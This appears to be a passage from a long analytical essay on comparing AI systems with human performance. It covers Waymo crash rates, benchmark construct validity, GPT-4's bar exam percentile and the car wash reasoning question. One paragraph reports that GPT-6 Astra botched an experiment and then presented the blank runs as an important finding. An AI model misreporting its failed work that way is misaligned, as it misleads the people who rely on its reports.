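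Human crash rates also vary by place. Waymo estimates that people have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so a national average would be misleading for both. Within each city, Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. Ignoring the type of road can distort the comparison just as badly. If people had 4 crashes per million miles on city streets and 1 on freeways, and drove equally far on each, they would average 2.5. A machine that matched people on both types of road but drove only on freeways would then appear 60 per cent safer.

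Self-driving car companies report almost every scrape, while people often don't report even crashes that injure someone. To correct for this, Waymo assumes that police never hear of 32 per cent of human injury crashes. Without that correction, its estimated reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers would be about 74 per cent rather than 82. IIHS instead read each of the companies' crash reports and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police. It decided that only 22 per cent of the 736 crashes met that standard, and 64 of those involved Waymo cars with nobody at the wheel.

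The IIHS results varied by city, from 76 per cent fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4 per cent more in Austin, where Waymo had driven little. In San Francisco the reduction was 35 per cent, though Streetsblog USA (2026) warns that this may reflect inconsistent decisions about which crashes count as reportable. The study was independent, but it relied on Waymo for mileage figures, which no law requires companies to disclose.

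Driverless cars also often travel empty, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes can artificially lower the injury rate because fewer people are there to be hurt. Waymo replies that crashes in which an airbag went off also fell by 82 per cent, and its airbags fire whether or not anyone is inside. Empty cars help a city that wants fewer injuries, but a passenger cares more about the risk per trip, and empty miles don't count towards any passenger's trip. Even if half of Waymo's miles were empty, its injury rate per mile with a passenger would double to 1.34, still about a third of the human figure.

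### Drunk, sober and imaginary drivers

The average driver is sometimes drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Goodall (2021), in *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles*, points out that a car with the average crash rate is "somewhere between drunk and sober". To measure the difference, he used a study that had recorded more than 3,500 people driving their own cars. Drivers were sober, rested, attentive and cautious in about 18.7 per cent of the driving sampled, but in only 12.3 per cent of the crashes. The crash rate for such driving was therefore about 0.66 times the overall rate, or about a third lower.

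If the same ratio held for injury crashes, Waymo's cars would still have about 73 per cent fewer than this model driver. This estimate is rough because Goodall's figures include bumps that did no damage, and alcohol may matter more in serious crashes. Real drivers who put their phones away also tend to find other distractions.

Waymo's researchers built a computer model of a driver who is never impaired and always has their eyes on the danger. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, tested it on 16 simulated emergencies based on fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. In each one, another road user did something unexpected, and the model and Waymo's software had to respond from the same position and speed. The software avoided 12 of the collisions and the model 10. The software also reduced the risk of serious injury by 93 per cent,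 compared with 84 per cent for the model.

Two collisions out of 16 is a small difference, and Waymo built both of the drivers being compared. But the model has an advantage no person has. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022) explain in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* that the model tries braking, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps whichever turns out best. Scanlon and his co-authors acknowledge that such a driver "does not exist in the human population".

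A city deciding whether to allow robotaxis should compare them with the drivers they would replace, including the drunk ones, rather than with a hypothetical driver who isn't available to take anyone home. Using all local drivers for the comparison is only an approximation, because a passenger might otherwise have called an Uber, taken a bus or driven home drunk. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) mentions a comparison with Uber drivers in San Francisco, but Waymo says that no public data would support one across many cities and kinds of crash.

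The attentive driver is a better standard for what to demand of a manufacturer. A company's cars could crash less often than the average human driver, and the company could still be negligent if it had left out a cheap improvement that would have prevented many of the remaining crashes.

Many people want a much larger margin. Goodall describes a survey in Tianjin, China, in which half the respondents would accept 0.20 deaths per 100 million miles from human drivers but only 0.028 from automated ones. In Sataua's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, says that for the cars to spread, "it's gotta be magnitudes safer". Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, complains in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that we expect these cars to be flawless while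 "quietly accepting a human driving record" that includes tens of thousands of deaths.

Adkins has the stronger argument about city streets. Waymo's figures imply about three more injury crashes for every million miles that people drive instead of its cars. Anyone who wants to wait for a safer machine should explain why the wait is worth those injuries. But Reimer has reason to be cautious about the figures, because Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, and data from older miles may not reflect how safe its current cars are.

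### What the average leaves out

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California. In a separate incident in San Francisco, a Waymo tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November the state's Department of Motor Vehicles called the company's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred its driverless cars from freeways. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides everywhere. Sataua reports that the company had done the same after similar incidents in May, and that its corrections hadn't solved the problem.

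The 82 per cent figure covers only surface streets, so the ban doesn't contradict it. But the ban does show why the figure shouldn't be applied to freeways, where Waymo has driven too little for a statistical comparison. Waymo says the incidents caused no injuries or collisions, so they wouldn't have raised its crash rate even if freeways had been included. Driving into a lane where people are working is still dangerous, even when the car hits no one.

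Driverless cars may have different kinds of crashes from human drivers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared the mix of crashes for several companies' driverless cars with the mix for people. The share of crashes involving only one vehicle was between a fifth and just over half of the share among people. In the more serious rear-end crashes, the driverless car was far more often the one in front. These differences mostly favour the machines, but they mean that a single percentage doesn't describe any particular danger well. On Waymo's own figures, injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96 per cent, but injury crashes in which one vehicle ran into the back of another fell by only 48 per cent. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the full IIHS study, found that Waymo's cars rear-ended others 91 per cent less often than people did, but that others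 rear-ended them only 40 per cent less often.

For this reason Waymo also tests its software on separate groups of emergencies. Kusano and colleagues warn that good overall results could otherwise hide poor ones in particular situations. The rarest outcomes remain uncertain however the researchers divide the data. Goodall gives a national rate of 1.13 deaths per 100 million miles for 2018. At that rate, we would expect only about three deaths in all the miles Waymo has driven, which is too few to show how much its cars reduce deaths.

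### Copies that fail together

Unlike human drivers, robotaxis may all run the same program, so they can all make the same mistake at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 cars come across an unfamiliar type of road sign one evening. If people are driving, each has a 1 per cent chance of getting it wrong, independently of the others. About 10 will get it wrong, and the chance that 30 or more will is below one in a million. If the cars all run one program, there is a 0.5 per cent chance that it can't handle the sign, in which case all 1,000 get it wrong. The program averages 5 mistakes, half as many as people, but its worst evening is far worse than any that people are likely to have.

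The timing matters only if mistakes do more harm when they happen together. If each mistake means a dented bumper, 1,000 at once are no worse than 1,000 spread over a year, and the program is the better choice. But if each one puts somebody in hospital, 1,000 in an evening would overwhelm the hospitals, and more people would die than if the same injuries had come a few at a time.

Shared errors also make second opinions less useful. If two people each independently miss 10 per cent of the mistakes in a document, together they miss only 1 per cent. Two copies of a program that always misses the same 5 per cent still miss 5 per cent. So although one copy misses half as many mistakes as one person, two copies miss five times as many as two people.

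Real cases are less extreme, because copies of a program see different traffic from different angles and so don't all fail at once. People share errors too. 85 per cent of the decision-science students made the same mistake about Linda, and fog or a public holiday makes many drivers worse on the same day. The three cars at Burlingame seem to have shared a failure, but three people could also have followed one another into a badly marked closure.

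When every car runs the same program, a correction can reach all of them, whereas other drivers learn nothing from one driver's narrow escape. The failed corrections after May show that this advantage isn't automatic. The ban also took all of Waymo's driverless cars off California's freeways at once, though they kept running on city streets. Human drivers aren't all barred from freeways when three of them ignore cones, but a ban on a single program would disrupt a city that had come to depend on it.

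### Who answers for a mistake

A court can convict a drunk driver who injures someone and take away their licence. Nobody can do this to a program, and some people think that is reason enough to keep a person in charge. But a court can make a driverless-car company pay, and regulators can restrict where its cars drive, as California did six days after the Burlingame incident. That may be more effective than punishing one driver, because the company can change how all its cars behave.

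Accountability only works if outsiders can find out what happened. Driverless-car companies must report crashes to the federal government, but Waymo is the only one that publishes its driverless mileage, so IIHS couldn't calculate a crash rate for the others. When a chatbot gives bad medical advice in a private conversation, a regulator may have nothing to examine. In such cases the lack of accountability is a disadvantage of using the machine, and the comparison should include it along with the error rate.

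In some jobs, part of the work is answering for the decision. A person who loses a job or goes to prison is owed reasons by somebody with the authority to reconsider. A machine that made fewer wrong decisions but left nobody to give those reasons and reconsider would do only part of the judge's or manager's job. Driving a taxi isn't much like this, and few passengers would accept several times the risk of injury to have a driver who can be held responsible.

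### A better choice, whatever its intelligence

None of this shows whether the machine is intelligent. According to Waymo, automatic emergency braking roughly halves the number of crashes in which a car runs into the one ahead, but nobody considers the brakes intelligent. A driverless car may owe much of its advantage to never drinking or getting tired, which doesn't require intelligence either.

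Mollick's standard can also give different answers about the same machine. A chatbot that gives mediocre medical advice might be the best option in a village with no doctor and a bad one next door to a good clinic, even though it is equally intelligent in both places.

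## Whether the same score means the same ability

The crediting argument works only if a test result means the same thing for a machine as for a person. Someone who passes a physics exam can probably also read a graph and notice when an answer is a thousand times too big, even if the exam tests neither skill. We assume this because these abilities go together in people, and because we know roughly how students learn physics. A machine might give the same answers even though these abilities don't go together in it and we don't know, even roughly, how it learned physics.

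Psychologists discuss this as *construct validity*, the degree to which a test measures the ability it claims to measure in the population tested. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that users care whether a system can do the mathematics needed to file their taxes or price their insurance, not about a mathematics benchmark for its own sake. Yet benchmark makers often assume that scores reflect such practical abilities. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, cites a review of 445 benchmarks that found that only 53.4 per cent had any evidence of construct validity.

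In a 2017 essay on mistaken predictions about AI, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that when people hear that a machine has performed some task, they credit it with the wider competence they would expect of a person who had done the same. If somebody tells you that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee in a park, you can assume they know what shape a Frisbee is and that people don't eat Frisbees. An image-labelling program of the time could produce the same caption without being able to answer questions about either fact.

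### What a pass is worth

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90 per cent of people who have some skill pass an exam, and so do 10 per cent of people without it. If you start at even odds that a candidate has the skill, a pass should raise your estimate to 90 per cent.

Now suppose that a machine has seen so many similar questions that it would pass 60 per cent of the time without the skill. With the skill it would pass 90 per cent of the time, as people do. The same pass now raises your estimate only to 60 per cent (odds of 90 to 60). In general:

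odds after a pass = odds before × P(pass | skill) / P(pass | no skill)

The fraction is 9 for people and 1.5 for the machine. You can't calculate the machine's fraction from its score alone, because you also need to know how often it would have passed without the skill. It could pass without the skill even if it had never seen the exact questions. The same doubt applies to a student who has crammed ten years of past papers, but no student can read as many as a language model can.

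More exams of the same kind may not help, since the machine could pass them all for the same reason, but a different kind of exam would. If the examiners wrote questions so unfamiliar that a machine without the skill would pass only 10 per cent of the time, and this machine passed that exam too, your estimate should rise from 60 per cent to about 93.

### GPT-4 and the bar exam

The best-known dispute about such a score began in March 2023 with OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report*. According to the report, GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on the Uniform Bar Exam, which many American states use to license lawyers. OpenAI put this at about the 90th percentile of test-takers. GPT-3.5, the previous model, had scored 213, around the 10th percentile.

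Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, could find no source for the 90th percentile in OpenAI's documents, but the figure matched a chart for a February sitting of the Illinois bar exam. Most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July, and repeat takers tend to score much lower than first-time takers. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeat takers. Martínez therefore compared GPT-4 with other groups.

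| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates, mostly repeat takers | About 90th percentile | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The last two rows are estimates, because the examiners don't publish percentiles. Martínez assumed that first-time scores follow a bell curve and worked out its shape from the average score and the pass rate. At the usual pass mark of 270, about 31 of every 100 first-time candidates fail. GPT-4 beat 62 of the 100, which means the 31 who failed and 31 of the 69 who passed, or 45 per cent of those who passed. The paper's abstract gives the figure as 48 per cent. According to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*, the researchers who first tested GPT-4 on the exam rejected Martínez's conclusion.

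Martínez also repeated the multiple-choice half of the exam and got almost the original result, with 75.6 per cent of answers correct compared with 75.7. The essay marks were harder to trust because the original graders hadn't followed the official marking procedure.

GPT-4's answers were the same whichever group Martínez compared them with, and even a genuine 90th-percentile score wouldn't have shown that it could practise law. Martínez notes that the exam covers general principles instead of any one state's law, and that a lawyer's daily work doesn't consist of answering multiple-choice questions. Both are reasons to doubt the exam as a measure of people's ability too. A third reason applies only to models, because people take the exam without books, while a model has absorbed so much text in training that it is in effect taking an open-book exam.

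We also know a lot about human candidates that the exam doesn't test. It doesn't check whether they invent court cases, because people who know enough law to pass hardly ever do. *Position* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) warns that scores on human exams encourage misplaced trust, and gives the example of three lawyers whom a federal judge in Wyoming sanctioned for citing fake cases that an AI had generated. The example illustrates a kind of failure that a good exam result wouldn't lead anyone to expect, though it isn't evidence that an exam result had impressed the lawyers.

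### Giving human tests to machines

Sühr and colleagues think that interpreting a model's score on a human test as a human trait is a basic error. Before comparing two groups' scores, they say, researchers have to establish *measurement invariance*:

F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

Here X is the score, ξ is the ability, g is the group, and F describes how likely each score is. The equation holds when test-takers with the same ability have the same chance of getting each score, whatever their group. An arithmetic test written in English violates this for people who are still learning English, because they will score lower than native speakers who are equally good at arithmetic. The invented exam above violates it too, because people without the skill pass 10 per cent of the time and machines without it pass 60 per cent of the time.

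Nobody can observe the ability directly, so psychologists look at how the answers to different questions go together. In the simplest model, the answer to question *i* is

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

where αᵢ is a baseline, λᵢ measures how strongly the answer depends on the trait, and εᵢ is noise. If λᵢ differs between people and language models, the question isn't measuring the same thing in both.

Personality tests show why similar scores may not mean the same thing for a model and a person. A test might ask you to rate from 1 to 5 how far you agree that you are talkative, and then that you are quiet. To score the second answer for talkativeness, the test reverses it, so that 4 becomes 2. A model that answers 4 to everything will average 3, which looks typical because human averages on one such test range from 2.89 to 3.66. But the model has agreed that it is both talkative and quiet, while people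 who call themselves talkative usually deny being quiet. Sühr and colleagues report that some chatbots tend to repeat the same answer in this way.

They compare giving a human test to a language model with putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. If the monitor read zero, we wouldn't conclude that the robot was dead. The comparison is good for personality but poor for many abilities. A pulse requires a heart, but a machine that can multiply any two numbers correctly can multiply, however it does so. The more closely a test samples the task we care about, the less we need to know about which other traits accompany a high score in people. We can say that GPT-4 could correctly answer about three-quarters of the bar exam's multiple-choice questions without establishing measurement invariance, but we would need something like it to infer from the same answers that GPT-4 would make a good lawyer.

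Kearns defends borrowing from psychology because psychologists have long had to estimate hidden traits from questions that aren't fully reliable. One mathematics benchmark may contain wrong answers or have leaked into a model's training data, but many benchmarks together can give a better estimate than any one of them. This works for errors that differ from test to test, but averaging won't correct the scores of a model that has practised for all the tests.

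François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) recommends adopting psychologists' methods but not their tests. A programmer can easily game a human intelligence test by studying the type of question, working out how to solve it and writing the solution into a program. In the 1960s, a program called ANALOGY did well on such questions in much this way, and its score reflected its programmer's intelligence more than its own. Chollet wants tests of whether a system can acquire new skills, which its developers can't supply in advance.

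Sühr and colleagues also want to use psychologists' methods to build tests for AI, so they are closer to Kearns and Chollet than the slogan "Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests" suggests. They are mainly arguing against people who treat an IQ score as showing the same thing in a model as in a person. But they acknowledge an unsolved problem with their own proposal. Psychologists calibrate a test on a sample of the people it is for, and nobody knows what a representative sample of language models would be. One public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, many of them variations on a few originals. Until researchers solve this problem, a test designed for AI won't automatically be more valid than one designed for people.

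### Scores that rise together

Brooks's example is out of date, because a current chatbot can caption the photograph and also tell you what shape a Frisbee is and whether you should eat it. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, which he attributed to a general factor he called *g*. Researchers have since found a similar pattern in language models, so part of what makes exams informative about people now seems to be true of models as well.

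Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how different benchmarks rank the same models. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means an identical order, the typical correlation between two benchmarks was 0.73. It was still 0.68 when they tested different kinds of skill, such as mathematics and coding. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), however, reports a correlation of only 0.04 between a coding test and a hard test of general knowledge, though some of its correlations may be based on as few as five models.

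Models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others, so Epoch AI can merge dozens of benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Zhu tested how much such a number can predict, using 96 versions of leading models, all scored on the same twelve benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid work or the use of software tools. Zhu predicted each of these four from the average of the other eleven, and the average accounted for 77 per cent of the differences between models. Using three factors instead of one average raised this slightly, to 81 per cent.

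This is good evidence that a benchmark score carries some information about performance on other tasks. But it compares models with each other, while the crediting argument depends on comparing models with people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three models score 20, 40 and 60 on a law exam and 5, 10 and 15 on real cases. Their exam scores predict their case scores perfectly. Suppose also that a person who scores 60 on the exam usually scores 80 on cases. Anyone who expected the same of the best model would overestimate its case score by 65 points.

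The common factor may also partly reflect the passage of time. Among children aged four to fourteen, shoe size and vocabulary are correlated because both increase with age. Newer models are likewise better than older ones at almost everything, so Epoch AI warns that benchmark scores will tend to correlate when they cover many years of models. Kearns argues that the factor often stands in for a model's size. In Zhu's data, release date accounted for about half the variation in the main factor. Removing the effect of date reduced that factor's share of what the benchmarks have in common from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent, but this estimate is so uncertain that the data are compatible with no drop at all.

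Sühr and colleagues suggest that benchmarks might collectively measure little more than the computing power spent on training. Even if they do, that training may have given the models real abilities. Years of schooling also raise children's scores in many subjects at once, and those children have learned something. For the crediting argument, it matters more whether any such abilities extend to tasks the models weren't trained for.

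Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at many tasks. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, but in the contingent world a high average would be a poor guide to how well a model does at a task the developers hadn't worked on.

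Epoch AI found slight evidence for the contingent world in a second, much weaker factor, which mostly distinguished Anthropic's Claude models from others. Models that scored high on it were good at long computer tasks but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. This fitted Anthropic's focus on coding, though the factor was only borderline statistically significant. The leading models of 2026 also had uneven strengths. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's model led the overall index with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering.

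The index's points don't represent equal amounts of ability, either. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares them to IQ points, whose spacing depends on the scale designer's assumptions. A rise from 150 to 160 may not be the same improvement as a rise from 160 to 170.

To distinguish the deep world from the contingent one, Epoch AI proposes finding an unusual task that models haven't trained on and checking whether scores on it follow the general factor. Outsiders can't easily tell which tasks qualify because they can't see what a model was trained on. Counting tangled loops may qualify, since models with high scores elsewhere still did far worse than people at visual tasks of that kind.

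### From benchmarks to real work

Some benchmarks now imitate paid work, which should make their scores better evidence of useful ability. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed three of them in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* and expected progress on them to correlate with real usefulness. But the tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained, so a high score wouldn't mean a machine could do a whole job.

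Two of the three tests show how much this matters, because both compare models with professionals and their results differ widely. GDPval is OpenAI's collection of realistic tasks from many occupations. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5.2 reached parity with industry experts on it, while the economic effects of AI remained muted. The Remote Labor Index uses complete freelance projects, such as architectural designs and animations, and measures whether the model's work is at least as good as what a paid professional delivered. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, GPT-5.5, a later model than GPT-5.2, met that standard on 6.3 per cent of projects. Claude Fable 5 met it on 15.8 per cent, up from 2.5 per cent for the best system when the benchmark came out.

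In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models work that Epoch AI's staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research, and marked the results as they would an employee's. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65 per cent of the requirements on average. They were also the top two models on Epoch AI's index. But Hong and colleagues counted 65 per cent as a failure, because they would have rejected the work or sent it back if a person had submitted it.

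Abilities can combine differently in a model than in a person. For example, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but set their word limit too low, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. A researcher who could design and run such an experiment would normally check why so many answers were blank, so we can usually assume a person has this ability once we have seen the rest of their work.

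These results don't mean that AI can do 65 per cent of the job. The models may have met the easier requirements and missed the hard ones. But people also have drafts sent back, and Hong and colleagues had removed a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt. Epoch AI now partly automates that step. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that neither of the next two models to top the index met the standard for an employee. Epoch AI could use the index to choose which models to try first, but its staff had to give them real work to find out whether they were good enough.

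## Whether people and machines fail for the same reasons

Two people can fail the same reading test, one because she left her glasses at home and the other because he never learned to read. We still believe that she can read, but that gives us no reason to believe that he can. Excusing a machine's failure because some people also fail is the same mistake if the machine fails for a different reason. Even a shared reason excuses the machine only if it is an auxiliary factor, like the forgotten glasses, and not a lack of the ability itself.

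### The car wash question

In February 2026 someone described on the social network Mastodon how four chatbots had answered a question about washing a car. The person asking wanted to wash their car and wrote, "The car wash is 50 meters away. Should I walk or drive?" All four recommended walking, but the right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash.

Opper, a company that sells access to many AI models through a single service, then put the question to 53 models. Wunderlich describes the results in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give its reasoning. On a single run, 11 models correctly chose "drive". When Opper asked each model ten more times, five were right every time and 33 were never right. The wrong answers typically said that 50 metres is a short distance and that walking saves fuel.

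Some of the right answers were no better reasoned. On the single run, Perplexity's model Sonar correctly answered that the user should drive, but its explanation was that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than a 50-metre drive. On the next ten runs, it gave the same explanation about food but answered each time that the user should walk.

The most common objection, according to Wunderlich, was that humans would fail too. Opper tested this, which people in these arguments seldom do. The company Rapidata asked 10,000 people the same question, with the same two options, and 71.5 per cent said drive. That was better than 46 of the 53 models (Wunderlich says 48, which doesn't match Opper's scores). But about 2,850 people got the question wrong, although Wunderlich's article begins by saying that "any human instinctively knows" the answer.

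GPT-5 was right on seven runs out of ten, which is too few runs to support Wunderlich's conclusion that it had answered "about as reliably as the average human". The 95 per cent confidence interval for its accuracy runs from roughly 35 to 93 per cent, so it could be far worse than the people in the poll or far better.

The share of people who answer correctly also doesn't measure how reliable any one person is. The poll would have come out at 71.5 per cent if everybody had a 71.5 per cent chance of getting the question right, if 71.5 per cent of people always got it right and the others never did, or if 43 per cent knew the answer and 57 per cent pressed a button at random. Only in the first case would the average person resemble a model that changes its answer from one run to the next. To find out which is true, someone would have to ask the same people again.

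The people had, in Wunderlich's words, "two buttons and no time to think", while the models had to write out some reasoning. We don't know why 28.5 per cent of people chose walking. They may have thought only about the distance, as the models apparently did, or misread the question, or wanted to get it over with. The poll is good evidence that people fail this question, but whether that excuses the models depends on why people fail.

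### How to find out why someone failed

Researchers usually look for the cause of an error by changing the test and seeing whether the error goes away.

| Method | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Change a detail that shouldn't affect the answer, or one that should | Whether the answer depends on the right facts |
| Give people more time, or let a model reason in writing first | Whether the first answer was hasty |
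| Pay people for correct answers | Whether they were trying |
| Give a hint that contains no new facts | Whether they had the knowledge but didn't use it |
| Ask the same question again later | Whether the error was a chance slip |
| Compare the errors of people and models question by question | Whether the same questions are hard for both |

Payment has no obvious equivalent for a language model, but researchers can use the other methods on both people and models. They have used several of these methods to study how models fail the car wash question, but have not used them to study how people fail it.

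### Moving the car wash

If you have remembered the car, it doesn't matter how far away the car wash is. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, used this fact to test seven models that anyone can download. They varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and asked the same models about going out for coffee, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. They measured how strongly each model leaned towards walking by its log-odds:

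s = log P(walk) − log P(drive)

A score of zero means the model is equally likely to output "walk" or "drive". A score of 2.3 means "walk" is ten times as likely as "drive", and −2.3 means the reverse.

Six of the seven models preferred walking to a car wash 100 metres away. As the distance grew, every model's preference for walking faded in much the same way as it did for a trip to a coffee shop, with correlations between the two curves of 0.80 to 0.97. The need to bring the car lowered the whole curve by a roughly constant amount. At 10 metres, for example, Qwen3-32B scored 8.4 for the coffee shop and 4.9 for the car wash. That difference cut the odds of walking by a factor of about 33, but they were still 134 to 1. The model didn't prefer driving until the car wash was 2 kilometres away.

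The car did affect these models' answers, but only as one factor weighed against the distance, when it should have been decisive. Hiding the distance moved every model towards driving, while hiding the purpose of the trip had smaller and less consistent effects. The size of these effects depended heavily on the replacement words, so Li and colleagues rely mainly on the curves.

The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, preferred driving to the car wash at every distance, but its preference changed with distance as the other models' did. It only slightly preferred walking even when the coffee shop was 10 metres away, so a small shift towards driving was enough to change its answer. In Opper's test, which used different wording and asked for reasoning, the same model recommended driving in only one of ten runs. Its correct answers in Li and colleagues' test were therefore poor evidence that it had understood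 the problem.

Someone could easily repeat this experiment with people. If most of those who answered "walk" at 50 metres answered "drive" at 5 kilometres, their mistake would look like the models'. If just as many still answered "walk" at 50 kilometres, they were probably answering at random, and we would learn nothing about the models from their failure.

### Driving when you could have walked

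*The Model Says Walk* also tests whether models answer correctly when a hidden requirement *doesn't* apply. A model that always recommends driving will pass the car wash test but will also wrongly recommend driving there to buy a gift card. Li and colleagues therefore wrote 100 pairs of questions in which a small edit removes the requirement, such as replacing a couch, which is too heavy to carry, with a lamp. Using many questions also answers a criticism in *BrainBench* (2026), a collection of 100 brainteasers, that a single question can't show how many kinds of problems models fail.

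The last column of the table covers the 16 pairs in which, as in the car wash question, some object has to be at the destination.

| Who answered | Chose the demanding option when it was necessary | Chose it when it was unnecessary | Chose it when necessary, car-wash type only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 96.5% | 9.8% | Not reported |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 96% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 100% |
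| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 47% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 28% |

These results date from July 2026, when some models almost always got this type of question right, though they also applied requirements that weren't there. Others still failed at least half the time. The ten models in the study said to drive in only 46 per cent of their answers, on average, when asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car. Newer models have come out since, but the original question is now a poor test of them because it may have been in their training data.

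The human raters did much better than the people in Opper's poll. The raters had training, and Li and colleagues paid them $35 an hour, so the difference may mean that many people in the poll were careless rather than incapable. But the raters answered different questions, and the researchers kept only pairs on which at least four out of five raters agreed, which makes the human scores higher than they would be on an ordinary set of questions.

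### Hints

A hint can show whether a model that says "walk" knows the car has to be there. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 a 100-metre version of the question twenty times under each of several sets of instructions. Without any instructions, the model never said "drive". When Jo added facts about the user, including that the car was parked in the driveway, it said "drive" 30 per cent of the time. When Jo instead told it to describe the situation and the task before choosing an action, it said "drive" 85 per cent of the time, although these instructions included no facts about cars.

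The model had described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 of those correct answers, and as getting the person there in the three wrong ones. Jo also followed up wrong answers by asking how the car would get washed if the user walked, and the model then corrected 95 per cent of the wrong answers it had given without instructions. Jo acknowledges that the follow-up reveals that something is wrong, but the model still had to identify the mistake.

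This is good evidence that the model had the knowledge but failed to use it, which makes its failure more like a slip. It also suggests that people might fail for the same reason. Someone choosing between two buttons with no time to think may also answer before considering what the trip is for.

Jo's second study, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), supports the idea that answering too early causes the error. A newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was right in all 100 trials with the short instructions. Jo then put the same instructions into the 60-line prompt of an interview-coaching product, which also included the instruction to "lead with specifics". The model was right in 0 of 20 trials with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another. One response began "Short answer: Walk." and went on to identify the reason for driving. The model couldn't reason privately before answering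 in these trials, so it gave its answer before working the problem out.

Jo never asked a question to which walking was the right answer, so instructions that simply made the model favour driving would have looked just as successful. Li and colleagues tried three kinds of instructions on four models. Only one of the twelve combinations reliably improved the model's ability to tell their paired questions apart, by 4 percentage points. But a general preference for driving doesn't explain all of Jo's results, because every answer in the 20 main trials of Sonnet 4.6 with the short instructions mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash.

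In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) make the broader claim that models have the knowledge they need, but prominent details, especially numbers, keep them from using it. They wrote 1,145 requests based on plans that can't work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or fuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station, and added figures that invite calculation. The best of the 12 models tested, Claude Opus 4.7, identified the problem and declined to go along with the plan in 54.8 per cent of cases, and GPT-5.5 did so in 45.5 per cent. The models failed more often on requests that contained more irrelevant numbers.

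To check that the models had the relevant knowledge, Wu and colleagues went back to four of them and either pointed out the problem or asked about it without the surrounding task. Over 90 per cent of the answers were then correct. But the researchers tested only cases in which the model had already noticed the problem and gone ahead anyway, so correct answers were to be expected. The result is weak evidence about cases in which a model never mentioned the problem, which made up 31 per cent of Claude Opus 4.7's answers.

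The scores also can't support a comparison with people, because no people took the test and the researchers selected requests that had made a strong model fail. Some people would probably start calculating too, particularly those used to school problems in which the numbers always matter, but we don't know how many.

### When beliefs interfere with logic

The evidence of a resemblance is better for logical reasoning. Many people accept the argument that all students read and some people who read write essays, so some students write essays. They are much less likely to accept that all students read and some people who read are professors, so some students are professors. Both arguments have the same invalid form, because the readers who write essays or work as professors might not include any students. People accept the first more readily because its conclusion is believable, which psychologists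 call a content effect.

In *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) tested people and models on three kinds of problem: arguments like those above, simpler problems with odd premises (if puddles are bigger than seas, are seas bigger or smaller than puddles?), and Wason's selection task. They wrote new problems so that the models couldn't have seen the answers in training. The participants were 625 people in Britain, who each answered one problem of each kind, and a later group of 360. The main models, including GPT-3.5 and versions of Google's PaLM 2, are now several generations old.

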